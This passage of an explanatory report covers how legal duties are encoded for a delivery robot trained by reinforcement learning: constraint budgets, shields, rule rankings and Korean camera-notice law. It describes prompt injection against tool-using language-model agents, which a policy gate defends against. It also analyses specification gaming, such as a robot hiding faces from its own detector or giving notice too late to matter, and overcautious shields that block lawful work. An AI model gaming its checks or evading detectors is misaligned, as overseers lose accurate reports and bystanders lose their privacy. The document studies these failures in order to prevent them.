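Constrained training removes the search by adjusting the penalty as learning goes on. The engineer chooses a budget d for the average number of violations per trip. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the usual method turns the constrained problem into this one:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

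J is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. It plays the part of the penalty, except that the algorithm changes it. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ according to how the policy did:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d))

Ĉ is the average number of violations in the latest batch of trips, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises before the next batch if the robot is over budget and falls if it is under. The engineer no longer needs to know g or p, because λ keeps rising until the measured violations come down. The scorer still measures the violations, so any it misses don't count against the budget.

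The multiplier can also differ from place to place. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trains robots with a multiplier that is a function of the state, to limit how far the policy departs from what a human operator does when stepping in. A delivery company could use the same method to let the penalty for speeding grow large outside a school and stay small on an empty street.

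This method handles a budget of zero badly, although zero looks like the natural choice for a legal duty. Ĉ can never be less than zero, so λ can never fall. Each unavoidable violation raises λ a little, and unless the engineer caps it, λ eventually passes 1,000 and the robot stays in the depot.

### Two routes and a budget

Suppose the robot can reach a customer by two routes. Route A earns 10 points but involves one violation, perhaps because the robot has to block a ramp to get through. Route B earns 6 points and involves no violations. The limit is an average of 0.25 violations per trip.

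If the robot takes route A on a fraction x of its trips, it averages 6 + 4x points and x violations per trip. The budget caps x at 0.25, so the robot does best by taking A on one trip in four, for an average of 7 points per trip.

No fixed penalty makes that policy the single best one. With a penalty below 4, route A is worth more than route B's 6, and the robot always takes A. With a penalty above 4, it always takes B. At exactly 4 both routes are worth 6, so taking A one time in four scores no better than any other mixture, including taking A every time.

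With the adjustable multiplier, a batch of trips on route A raises λ by 0.75η, and a batch on route B lowers it by 0.25η. Once λ reaches about 4, it stays near that value while the policy switches between routes, with one batch on A for every three on B. The average over the whole training run meets the budget. But an engineer who stops training and copies the network onto the robot gets the policy from that moment, which either always takes A or always takes B.

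Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this can happen in very simple problems. In one, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in another region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the rewards is guaranteed to teach the agent to do this. They instead treat λ as part of the agent's state. The agent learns how to act at every value of λ and keeps updating λ while it operates after training. They prove that the long-run average then meets every constraint with probability one, and that the reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. The proof requires that some policy do strictly better than the constraint demands, so it does not cover a violation budget of zero.

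On the pavement, the remedy would lower the robot's penalty a little after each lawful trip. After about three such trips the penalty drops below 4, and the robot takes route A and blocks the ramp. This behaviour is optimal for the problem as the engineer wrote it and meets the budget exactly, but the law prohibits blocking the ramp on any trip. The company would also struggle to call the violation an accident, because its own software had scheduled it.

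### A limit for each trip

Singh and colleagues tested a way to stop good trips from paying for bad ones. Ordinary methods average the violations over many episodes and then judge the average. Theirs judges each episode on its own totals and then averages the judgements. If R is an episode's reward and v its number of violations, the episode scores

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v))·R − ρv

The function σ is a smooth switch between 1 and 0, k is the number of violations allowed in an episode, and ρ is a small penalty for each violation. With k set to 1, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8 per cent of its reward and an episode with two keeps 0.2 per cent. Later episodes cannot make up for the lost reward. At each step the agent receives the change in u since the last step, and it can observe its running totals, so it can tell when it has reached the limit.

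The researchers compared three agents that earned similar rewards under the ban on killing. The constrained agent was allowed an average of 0.5 kills per episode, which appears stricter than the limit of one kill in any single episode.

| Training method | Average reward | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one kill per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
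| Constrained training, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed low penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The difference between the top two rows is small. It was much larger under a second rule, which capped the wood an agent could harvest and counted each unit over the cap as a violation. Under that rule, the agent with the per-episode limit exceeded one violation in 10 per cent of episodes, compared with 55 per cent for the constrained agent. Their averages over the worst tenth of episodes were 1.14 and 3.73. The exact size of these figures is uncertain because they come from three training runs per setting in a single game, and one run under the wood rule collapsed. The researchers did rule out the possibility that seeing its running totals was enough to improve an agent's results. They showed the same totals to an agent with an ordinary fixed penalty, and its worst episodes barely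 improved.

The per-episode limit reduced reward about as much as the constraint did. The agent with the limit averaged 2.9 points below the unconstrained agent's 37.1, and the constrained agent averaged 2.7 below, a difference well within the margin of error. Allowing two or four kills instead of one did not increase reward and made the worst episodes worse.

For a legal duty, though, a limit of one is a problem. The agent that reliably kept to it killed a creature in about half of its episodes, because the first kill carried little penalty. With the limit at zero, kills almost disappeared, and the average reward was 30.9. The plain penalty of 10 points did about as well, with a kill in 1 per cent of episodes and an average reward of 31.8. Per-episode scoring is most useful where the rule contains an allowance, such as a permit for one stop in a loading bay on each delivery. Where the rule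 has no allowance, a sufficient penalty deters every violation, so the delivery robot would take route B every time.

*Saute RL* (2022) aims for a stricter limit by adding the remaining budget to the robot's state, so that training can keep every episode under the cap, not just the average. Singh and colleagues list a comparison with this method as future work.

### A price or a prohibition?

A penalty of 4 points for blocking a ramp works like a price, because a robot that gains 5 points by blocking the ramp will still block it. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether legal penalties should work this way. The classic treatment is Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). The teaching site Living Economics describes a price as a cost for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden. Many people think of a parking fine as the price of a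 convenience, but few think that a fine for drunk driving entitles anyone to drive drunk.

The economist Steven Landsburg takes the price view of speeding. In a newspaper column that Liberty Unbound quotes and disputes, he argues that a driver who would pay $500 to do 25 mph in a 20 mph zone ought to speed. The argument for this view is that if a breach does harm h and the authorities catch it with probability p, a fine of h/p makes the offender's expected payment equal to the harm. The operator will then break the rule only when it gains more than others lose, which a society that adds up gains and losses should want. Pricing violations also allows for some risk. A city that admits robots to its pavements has already accepted that some of them will bump into people, and insisting on zero violations would keep all robots off the pavements.

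On this view, the engineer should base the penalty on the harm, as h/p. The formula at the start of this section, g/p, uses the robot's gain because it was meant to stop the breach altogether. The two formulas can give very different penalties. Blocking a ramp for 20 seconds may gain the robot 2 points and do 20 points of harm, or almost none if nobody is there. An engineer who picks a number without choosing between the formulas unknowingly takes a side in the dispute.

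One argument for prohibiting a robot from touching people without permission is that it leaves the choice to the person touched. A penalty, even a fair one, leaves that choice to the operator, and the points deducted from the robot's reward do not compensate the person it pushes. Harm is also hard to quantify, whereas a legislature may know quite well what conduct it wants. And the law often responds to a breach by requiring something other than payment. The San Mateo ordinance requires a business to stop a robot that has hurt someone, however much the business would pay to keep using it.

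In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for prohibiting illegal actions by AI agents, meaning software that can do computer work as well as a human expert. In high-stakes settings such as government, they argue, an agent should be loyal to the people it works for only within the law, and should refuse illegal instructions. They accept that making developers and users liable for their agents' actions gives those people a reason to keep the agents lawful. But liability can be a weak safeguard, for instance where officials have legal immunity, so they also want obedience to the law designed into the agent. Liability is similarly weak when a delivery company can absorb its fines as a business expense, though O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss delivery robots.

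Their proposal has a legal difficulty, because the law binds persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) concedes that telling an AI to follow the law is a bit like telling cows to. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties directly on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, identifies their central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. The delivery robot doesn't need this status, because its operator already has the duties. The operator can still decide whether its robots treat a breach as an expense.

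Prohibiting violations doesn't have to keep the robot in the depot. The engineer can swap the objective and the constraint, setting a minimum score for deliveries and training the robot to commit as few violations as possible while meeting it. With a minimum of 6 points a trip, the robot takes route B every time. On a street where one outing in a hundred goes wrong whatever the robot does, it still goes out and keeps violations to that rate. The minimum has to be modest, because requiring 7 points a trip would make the robot commit the violation on every fourth delivery. Using this method also assumes that the robot should be out at all, which is a decision for the city that issues the permits.

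## When should a rule be enforced outside the learned policy?

Penalties and budgets train the robot to avoid breaking a rule but leave it able to do so. Outside enforcement removes that ability by putting a checker or a switch between the policy and the wheels. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses the older terms "regimentation" for blocking a forbidden act before it happens and "sanctioning" for penalising it afterwards. Regimentation suits rules that a machine can check in advance and whose violation is serious even when it is rare, such as the rule against entering the road at a red light. It works badly where breaking a rule is sometimes the least bad option, or where nobody can say beforehand what counts as a breach.

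### Four ways to block an action

Action masking changes the last step of the policy. The network gives each action a probability, and the mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark, write φ(s, a) = 1 if a checker has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The masked policy is then

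π′(a|s) = φ(s, a)·π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s, b)·π(b|s)

At a red light, a network might assign probabilities of 0.7 to advancing, 0.2 to waiting and 0.1 to backing up. The mask removes advancing, and the other two probabilities rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The checker must examine every action at every step, so computing time grows with the number of actions. This makes masking awkward for commands that vary continuously, such as wheel speeds.

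A shield that checks predicted next states usually acts after the policy has chosen a command. It calculates every position that the robot and the people around it could reach given that command. It allows the command only if no outcome breaks a rule and every outcome leaves the robot at least one permitted action. Otherwise it substitutes a random permitted command, a fixed fallback such as braking, or the permitted command closest to the original. If the policy outputs 2 metres per second under the 1.34 cap, the closest permitted command is 1.34, while the braking fallback would stop the robot.

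Enforcing a rule with a shield outside the learned policy gives the strongest guarantee of any software method. If the robot starts with a permitted action available, every later state has one too, so it never has to break a rule. But the guarantee depends on a model that covers everything that can happen on the street and on sensors whose errors stay within a stated limit. An early version, which compiled temporal-logic formulas into a shield in advance, was practical only in small environments because the computation grew exponentially with the number of states.

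Ashton, who discusses the shield as a "legal oracle", also reports that when outcomes are uncertain, the engineer must choose how much risk to let through. Even a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per second allows a breach on about one in 1,700 ten-minute trips, if the robot spends the whole trip at that limit.

A normative supervisor reasons about the rules at each step. Neufeld's version uses the theorem prover described earlier, here to filter out actions that break the rules, and the policy picks the best of those that remain. The supervisor needs labels but no model of how the street will change, and the prover's running time grows only linearly with the size of the rule set. Its guarantee is narrower than the shield's because it covers only the present step, so the supervisor could allow a lawful move that leaves the robot with no lawful move a second later.

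A physical interlock is a switch or circuit that acts without the robot's main software, such as a bumper that cuts power to the motors on contact. It needs no model or learned labels, and it still works if the computer crashes. But it can enforce only what a simple sensor detects, and it always responds the same way. According to Qin and colleagues, safety standards for industrial and service robots require emergency stops and human override, so an operator may need an interlock whatever else it installs.

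### When every action breaks a rule

The delivery robot has just left a crossing and climbed a kerb ramp onto a pavement barely wider than itself. A wheelchair user is coming the other way and must pass it to turn the corner. The robot can advance, wait or back up. Advancing would bring it closer to her than the half-metre the rules require. Waiting would obstruct an accessible path. The crossing light has turned red, so backing up would put the robot in the road unlawfully.

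A mask sets φ to 0 for all three actions, so the formula above becomes zero divided by zero. The software then either fails or falls back on a default, which is usually to stop the motors. Stopping is the same as waiting, so the robot blocks the path although nobody decided that this was the least serious breach.

Ashton compares such cases to deadlock, the term in software verification for a state with no way forward, and suggests that a regulated environment may need a "meta ordering of laws". The city might rank keeping clear of people first, staying out of the road at red second, and keeping the path open third. Advancing would then break the first rule and backing up would break the second, so the robot waits, which breaks only the third. When the light changes, the robot can lawfully back up and let her through. The normative supervisor has a similar fallback. *Deontic Paradoxes in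 ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes how it has Pac-Man take a "least evil" action when no action complies.

Ranking violations can go wrong when the checker evaluates only one step at a time. Suppose a robot is blocking someone's path and can clear it only by backing into the road against a red light. The city scores blocking the path at 1 point a second and standing in the road at red at 10 points a second, and the light will stay red for another minute. Waiting scores better at every step, so the robot blocks the path for the full minute, for a total of 60 points. A strict ranking would also keep it there, however long the light stayed red. Backing into the road for the five seconds the person needs to pass would score only 50, so a checker that adds up violations over the next minute would have the robot back up, provided the road is empty and stays empty.

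Better still, the robot could have stayed on the far side of the road. A shield that looked far enough ahead to cover both the crossing and the narrow stretch would have held it there until the pavement was clear. Ashton notes that a person with no lawful option may be able to plead necessity in mitigation. An operator would presumably find that harder to argue if its robot had put itself in that position.

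### Collision rules at sea

When two powered vessels are on a collision course, the international collision regulations often require one to give way and the other, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed. A stand-on vessel that stopped would break this rule. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these rules in temporal logic and used an action mask to enforce them on a simulated container ship.

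Their checker has a mode for each kind of encounter. If no other vessel is on a collision course, the learner may take any action. If its ship must give way, the checker searches for manoeuvres that begin with a turn of at least 20 degrees, large enough for the other crew to notice, and that end with the ships off a collision course. The mask then permits only actions that start such a manoeuvre. If the ship must stand on, the mask permits only holding course and speed. An emergency mode overrides all of these if the other vessel could reach the ship's path within three minutes, whatever it does. Among the remaining rules, the duties to give way rank above the duty to stand on.

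The researchers trained ten copies of each type of agent for three million steps and tested them on 600 invented encounters. One type had no traffic rules. A second had a reward term that depended on the other ship's distance, bearing and speed of approach. A third had the same reward and trained with the mask on.

| Agent | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per trip | Steps under emergency control |
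|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic rules | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | none |
| Rules in the reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | none |
| Rules in the reward, mask added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 9.96% |
| Rules in the reward, mask on from the start | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.18% |

The reward term barely reduced violations, but it measured collision risk and did not penalize the agent for each breach of the formal rules. A normative restraining bolt would do so, which makes this result weaker evidence against penalties than it seems. The evidence for the mask is clearer, since it eliminated violations in these tests and an agent trained with it lost little of its ability to reach the goal.

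The zeros in the violations column follow from a proof, unlike the zeros for collisions, which were only observed. The regulations require a ship in an emergency to minimise risk but don't specify how, so Krasowski and Althoff designed the emergency manoeuvres using their own judgement and could not verify them formally. They also tuned the timing of the rules by hand and left for future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied. They assumed perfect knowledge of the other ship's position.

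When three ships meet, one may have to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away for another, and the regulations don't specify which duty takes priority. Krasowski and Althoff limited their study to two ships for this reason, and they want regulators to fill the gap. A pavement robot may meet five people at once, and its operator will have to decide how to rank its duties if the city has not done so.

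### Roads and physical robots

Provably safe methods have been applied to traffic law less than the number of driving papers suggests. Krasowski and colleagues list 18 entries on autonomous driving among the methods they survey, but they report that the field as a whole mostly checks whether a system remains stable, reaches a target or avoids an unsafe region. Real traffic involves more complex rules, and their example is waiting at a red light, then moving off safely but quickly at green. Some of the surveyed work ran on hardware, including a small racing car and a robot arm, which shows that a checker can run fast enough for a moving machine but does not test whether it represents the law correctly.

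Qin and colleagues built an enforcement layer for robots that carry out longer tasks, and tested it in simulation. The layer checks each proposed action against explicit policies, then monitors the robot as it carries the action out. In 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during execution, robots carried on unsafely in every case without the layer and in 22.2 per cent of cases with it.

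Rival systems with a check before the action did equally well at that stage, but none detected violations that began later. Such violations can arise during any command that takes more than a moment. A shield might approve "roll to the next corner" on an empty pavement, but the command would become unlawful if a queue formed outside a bakery halfway along. The delivery robot's shield should therefore check each short movement again, even after it has approved the route. An outside layer also does not by itself guarantee compliance, since about one unauthorised action in 26 got through.

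### Should the robot train with the shield on?

The sea experiment suggests that the mask should be in place during training. Adding it afterwards cut the rate of reaching the goal from 90.7 to 47.6 per cent. Krasowski and Althoff think the mask pushed those agents into situations they had rarely or never met in training. On 49 less critical encounters taken from real traffic records off the US coast, the same change reduced the rate only from 84.7 to 82.4 per cent. A robot with a shield added after training may therefore work well on quiet streets but often fail to finish its deliveries on busy ones.

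Training with a shield can also leave the policy dependent on it. If the policy commands 2 metres per second and the shield cuts this to the cap of 1.34, the simplest training method records the command of 2 with the reward earned at 1.34. Both commands then earn the same reward, so the policy doesn't learn to stay under the cap, and the robot exceeds it if the shield fails.

The usual remedy is to penalize the agent each time the shield intervenes. If each intervention deducts 0.05 points, the agent does better by requesting the lawful speed. Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield substituted a random safe command or the closest safe one. The penalized agents also earned more than the average for agents with no shield.

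An engineer can instead record the command that the shield actually sent. In the drone tests, this helped when the shield chose the closest safe command but hurt when it chose a random one. The harm was most visible with PPO, which is designed to train on data from its own current policy. Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalizing the policy when the shield intervenes, where possible, though they warn that in other tasks the learner might exploit the penalty. A penalty also passes on the shield's mistakes, because a policy that is penalized whenever an overcautious shield intervenes will learn to be overcautious too.

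A mask prevents the learner from trying forbidden actions, so there is no intervention to penalise. Training therefore does not teach the learner to rank those actions low, and its behaviour without the mask is unknown. The sea study did not test the masked agent with its mask off. An operator could run that test in a simulator before relying on the policy in the street.

### Training on the gate's verdicts

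*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) measures what happens when a checker's decisions become training data. It studies language-model agents rather than robots. The agents use software tools to do banking, travel and office tasks, while attackers plant instructions in the text that the tools return. A gate compiled from a written security policy checks each action, such as a money transfer, and blocks those that the policy forbids.

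Yu ran the agent many times and used the gate to grade the recordings. Runs that finished the task without a forbidden action became good examples, while those with one became bad examples, cut off just after the offence. Training then made the agent more likely to produce the good runs than the bad ones. On tasks held back from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2 to 10.3 per cent with the gate off. With the gate on, the share of runs in which it intervened fell from 39.2 to 8.8 per cent, a figure from a single training run.

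The comparison groups show that the gate's verdicts accounted for much of the reduction in violations. When Yu used failed runs without violations as the bad examples, 31.9 per cent of the trained agent's runs still contained a violation. With failures of any kind, about half of which included a violation, the figure was 20.2 per cent. However, the same gate defined violations in training and counted them in the test, so these figures measure obedience to the gate. The agent would also learn any errors in how the gate applies the policy.

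Copying the method carries a risk. In one training run, success on travel tasks that required the agent to change something, such as making a booking, fell from 64.3 per cent to zero, while success on the same kind of task stayed the same in banking and rose in office work. Yu concludes that the agent learns most from the gate's verdicts when an action appears in both permitted and forbidden settings. If a simulator only ever put the delivery robot at red lights, the robot could learn never to cross a road. Violations remained after training, so Yu keeps the gate in place as a backstop, and a robot operator should do the same.

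### Overcaution, lost performance and judgement

A shield blocks any action it cannot prove lawful. Suppose a pedestrian could move at 2 metres per second in any direction, and the robot needs one second to stop. To guarantee a half-metre gap, the shield must keep the robot at least 2.5 metres plus its braking distance from everyone. On a pavement two metres wide, the robot could never pass anybody. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a vehicle stands at the side of the road forever.

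Engineers can reduce this caution by assuming that other people behave normally. In Krasowski and Althoff's work on ships, the ordinary checks are based on a prediction that the other ship will hold its course, and only the emergency check allows for anything it might do. Many designers also settle for "legal safety", which does not count violations that other people make unavoidable. A court would probably take a similar view if someone ran into a stationary robot. But the guarantee then holds only while other people behave as the model assumes.

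The loss in performance is real but easy to overstate. At sea, the masked agent reached its goal 4.4 percentage points less often than the agent with rules in its reward, and its average trip took 647 seconds, compared with 544. However, the faster agent broke the rules more than twice per trip, which may explain some of its advantage. Krasowski and Althoff suggest another explanation, that the mask limited the agent's exploration. The drone results show that a shield need not lower the reward, but the drone's task was to hover steadily, so the safe action was usually also the useful one, which is less often true for a delivery robot.

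The hardest objection to answer is that applying legal rules takes judgement. Someone has to reduce vague terms such as "crowding" to labels for both a shield and a penalty, so moving the rule into the reward does not avoid the problem. But a wrong label does less harm in a penalty, where it changes the reward by a few points in training, than in a shield, where it stops the robot in the street every time the error occurs. The engineer can therefore enforce the clear part of a rule outside the policy, such as a minimum passing gap, and use penalties for the vaguer part. Cases that neither can settle need a person, such as the on-site supervisor that the San Mateo ordinance requires.

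## How can a duty to give notice be encoded?

South Korea has one of the clearest laws on telling people that a moving camera is filming them, and delivery robots already work there. ZDNet Korea's *[기고] 로봇 등이 수집하는 영상 정보, 프라이버시 보호는?*, a 2024 column, mentions a robot delivery service that the delivery platform Yogiyo had just launched in Songdo, a district of Incheon. So suppose our delivery robot works on a Korean pavement.

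### The Korean rule on moving cameras

The Personal Information Protection Act covers cameras that people wear, carry or mount on movable objects, according to KLRI's official translation, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023). In *PIPC Publishes New Guideline* (2024), the law firm Yulchon lists robots among the devices covered.

In the English text given in Prighter's *Restriction on Operation of Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, Article 25-2 prohibits filming identifiable people in public places for work purposes unless the operator has a legal ground. Consent is one, but a robot can hardly collect it from everyone it passes. A more practical ground applies when the operator has clearly indicated the filming, the person has not refused, and the filming is reasonable and unlikely to infringe the person's rights unduly. Not refusing therefore counts as permission only if the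 person has had notice. Incheon airport relies on this ground for 14 information robots, six cart robots and two self-driving carriers, according to Incheon International Airport Corporation's *Video Information Processing Device Operation and Management Policy*.

The operator must also signal that it is filming, whichever ground it relies on. The Act mentions light, sound and signboards as ways to do this. Article 27-2 of the decree, as given in Prighter's *Indication of Photographing with Mobile Visual Data Processing Devices*, adds written notices, announcements and equivalent means, and requires that people can "easily recognize" the filming. The Act also bars everyone from filming in places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms, except for rescue and first aid.

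Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission published a guide to these rules in October 2024. Under the guide, operators of autonomous vehicles should state on the front and both sides of the vehicle that it is filming and who operates it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. The ZDNet Korea column adds that the guide suggests a QR code with further details, and that a remotely monitored service robot should stop filming where it might intrude on people's privacy.

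More recent guidance has concentrated on smart glasses, whose cameras sit in ordinary-looking frames. In November 2026 the Commission advised wearers to tell people nearby when they are filming at close range and to stop if anyone refuses, according to 세계일보's *‘AI 안경’으로 몰래 촬영?*. Later that month, lawmakers proposed two bills that would require a recording indicator wearers cannot disable and extend the duty to give notice to private filming, according to The Korea Times' *New bills target stealth recording with AI glasses* (2026). Neither bill would change much for a delivery company, which already has to give notice because it films for business.

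### How far European guidance on smart glasses reaches

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a statement on smart glasses on 13 October 2026. It recommends that the glasses signal recording with a light or sound that operates by default, is hard to disable and is easy for bystanders to notice (A&O Shearman, *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement*, 2026). The statement is not legally binding (UA.News, *EU regulators call for recording signals on smart glasses*), and it defines smart glasses as wearables, so it does not directly cover robots.

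The Board's case for a recording indicator also applies to delivery robots, because a passer-by cannot tell by looking at one whether its cameras are recording. Part of the Board's reasoning does not apply, since it depends on smart glasses looking like ordinary glasses. The Board also says that consent obtained after recording is invalid, which supports giving notice early. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts some purely personal filming, but a delivery company could not use that exemption. The Board plans to keep studying "similar audio-visual devices", which might one day include robots.

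The advice on disabling the light needs some adapting for robots. The worry with glasses is that the wearer will tape over the light. A robot's operator might do the same, and a policy that controls the light might switch it off if that earns more reward.

A light would probably not be enough notice in Europe. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, says in *Smart glasses* that an indicator light alone does not meet the GDPR's information duties. According to Euro Security's *European Court of Justice establishes clear rules for body cameras*, the EU's Court of Justice has pointed to a tiered model for these cameras, in which the operator's contact details and the purpose of recording are visible on the spot. A robot could display both on a printed panel.

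### Writing the violation specification

Under Korean law, the robot needs separate rules for notice, refusal and barred places. Engineers can build them from four labels. All except "barred" apply to each person separately:

- "film" is true while a camera captures images in which the person is identifiable.
- "told" becomes true once she has had a signal that she could easily recognise.
- "refused" becomes true two seconds after she objects.
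- "barred" is true inside a place where the Act prohibits filming.

"Told" and "refused" stay true until the person is out of range. To remember her refusal for the return trip, the robot would have to recognise her, and so keep data about someone who had just objected to being filmed.

| Duty | Violation specification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | ◇(film ∧ ¬told) | 2 points per person per second |
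| Respect a refusal | ◇(film ∧ refused) | 5 points per person per second |
| Do not film in barred places | ◇(film ∧ barred) | Shield |

As with the kerb byelaw, the automaton resets after each penalty. The robot can therefore avoid further penalties by giving notice late, although that does not make the earlier filming lawful.

Each label contains a legal judgement. An engineer may be wrong to omit the "film" label when the robot uses images only to steer and then discards them, since the airport's policy lists robot navigation as a purpose of filming under Article 25-2. The label may still apply if the robot blurs faces before storage, which the ZDNet Korea column gives as an example of good design, because the Act counts pseudonymised data (data that cannot identify someone without additional information) as personal information.

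The engineer also added the two-second allowance after a refusal, to give the robot time to stop safely. The Act contains no such allowance, so a lawyer should approve it, or the company should set it to zero and find a faster way to stop filming.

### A woman with a phone

A woman is walking towards the robot, looking at her phone. Both move at 1 metre per second, so the gap closes by 2 metres each second. The robot has cameras on every side, and she is identifiable within 10 metres. The robot loses 0.1 points each second, as before, and another 0.3 for each spoken announcement, to discourage needless noise.

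If the robot passes silently, she is within range for 11 seconds, from 10 metres in front of it to 10 metres behind. She never looks up, so the robot loses 22 points.

Suppose instead that it announces the filming when she is 12 metres away:

| Second | Distance | What happens | Labels true | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | Robot speaks, she looks up | told | 0.4 |
| 2 | 10 m | She comes into identifiable range | film, told | 0.1 |
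| 3 | 8 m | She holds up a hand and says no | film, told | 0.1 |
| 4 | 6 m | Robot brakes | film, told | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 m | Robot stands still, shutters closed | told, refused | 0.1 |

If the robot keeps filming after second 4, it spends another 8 seconds within range of her and loses 40 points for ignoring the refusal. If it waits with every shutter closed until she is more than 10 metres behind, it is delayed by 15 seconds and loses 1.5 points. If it instead reopens the front camera as soon as she has passed and keeps the rear one closed until she is out of range, the delay falls to 5 seconds. Over the whole encounter, it then loses only 0.8 points more than it would by rolling past with no rules in place. While its cameras are closed, the robot needs a range sensor, which measures distance without taking pictures, to detect when she has passed.

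The penalty here is large enough to discourage filming without notice even if the scorer misses most of it. If the scorer detected only one second in twenty, the robot would still lose an average of 1.1 points by staying silent, more than the 0.8 it would lose by announcing and giving way.

The harder case is a person the robot cannot notify, such as a man walking ahead in headphones. If two such people were each in range for 11 seconds, the robot would lose 44 points, more than the 40 it earns on a ten-minute trip, so it would score higher by staying in the depot. Engineers could let it stay back out of range, or ask the regulator whether a proper sign and light are enough for people who never look. "Easily recognize" could mean that the signal must be easy to recognise in general, or that each person must have had a real chance to recognise it from where they were. Under the general reading,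 "told" would be true for the man in headphones, and the penalty would disappear.

### Do people notice the signal?

The "told" label is only as reliable as the evidence on what people notice, and most of that evidence comes from smart glasses. Carey (2026) reports in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe* that Hamburg's data protection commissioner said his office had tested the recording light on Meta's glasses and found it too faint to see reliably in normal daylight. Luxembourg's regulator warns that visibility also depends on the viewing angle, and the French regulator, CNIL, says in *Smart glasses* that such signals have a limited range. A robot can carry a much larger lamp than glasses can, which should help with brightness, but people facing the other way still won't see it.

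Surveys suggest people want more than a light. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, 41.3 per cent of bystanders considered indicator lights sufficient, but only 6.1 per cent believed lights alone were enough. The figures presumably differ because the questions were worded differently, and both measure opinion, not whether anyone noticed a light. Bystanders were also more interested than wearers in phone notifications. A robot could broadcast such a notification, but it would reach only people with a compatible phone.

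*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier work by Koelle and colleagues in which participants found status lights too subtle and strongly preferred a physical shutter, because they could see that the camera was covered. A visible shutter on the delivery robot would also let the woman see it close when she refuses, so she would know that the robot has responded.

Lights and shutters don't help people who cannot see them. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), an interview study of people with visual impairments, participants worried about drones filming them without their knowledge, and some wanted to know what a robot was capturing and why. A blind pedestrian should count as "told" only if the notice was audible. The robot may not know who is blind, which is a reason for it to speak to anyone who has shown no sign of noticing the light.

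None of these studies measured whether passers-by notice a recording signal on a moving robot. The closest is *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), a field study in which 29 passers-by helped a robot that needed assistance in the street over 15.5 hours. This shows that some people will engage with a robot in public, but not that they would notice it was filming.

An operator could collect the missing data by stopping people after they pass the robot and asking whether it was filming. In training, the engineers could then replace the yes-or-no label with q, the probability that a person knows, and deduct 2(1 − q) points a second. If 40 per cent of those who approached from the front in daylight knew, the deduction for that group would be 1.2 points a second. The robot would lose fewer points by moving to where people are more likely to see its light. The operator would have to repeat the test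 as robots become familiar, since people may stop looking.

### Obeying the formula without informing anyone

A learner will find the way to make "told" true that loses the least reward, which may not involve informing anyone. If announcements carry no penalty, the best policy may be to talk continuously from the restaurant to the customer's door. Everyone within earshot then counts as told, so the robot is never penalized for failing to give notice, but residents soon learn to ignore the noise, as they ignore a reversing alarm on a building site. The 0.3-point deduction for announcements discourages constant talking, and engineers could increase it when everyone nearby has already been told.

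A light that stays on even when the cameras are off has a similar defect, because people cannot tell from it whether the device is filming. This does not conflict with the European advice to have indicators on by default, which applies while the device is recording.

If "told" means only that the light flashed while a person was within 6 metres, the robot can satisfy the rule by flashing at people's backs. The engineers can instead require that the person was facing the light, or that the robot spoke. But checking which way someone is facing means analysing their head more closely than the delivery requires, so a stricter notice rule can lead to more intrusive sensing. In training, the simulator already has data on where each simulated pedestrian is looking, so the engineers can use it to score the policy and leave the gaze detector off the robot.

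The robot can also avoid the trigger. If it can turn its cameras, it may learn to point them at the ground when someone approaches, which protects the person's privacy but could lead to a collision. Worse, if the "film" label comes from the robot's own person detector, the policy may learn to keep people at the edge of the picture, where the detector misses them but the recording still shows their faces. During training, engineers should calculate "film" from the simulated positions of the people and the cameras, so that evading the detector doesn't change the label.

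Late notice is another loophole. A robot that speaks just as it draws level with the woman has given notice, but she has no time to object before it films her. The Korean legal ground relies on people not refusing, so the notice should come early enough for them to refuse before being filmed. An engineer could make "told" become true only two seconds after the signal. In the example, the robot would then have to speak from about 14 metres away and would need a louder speaker.

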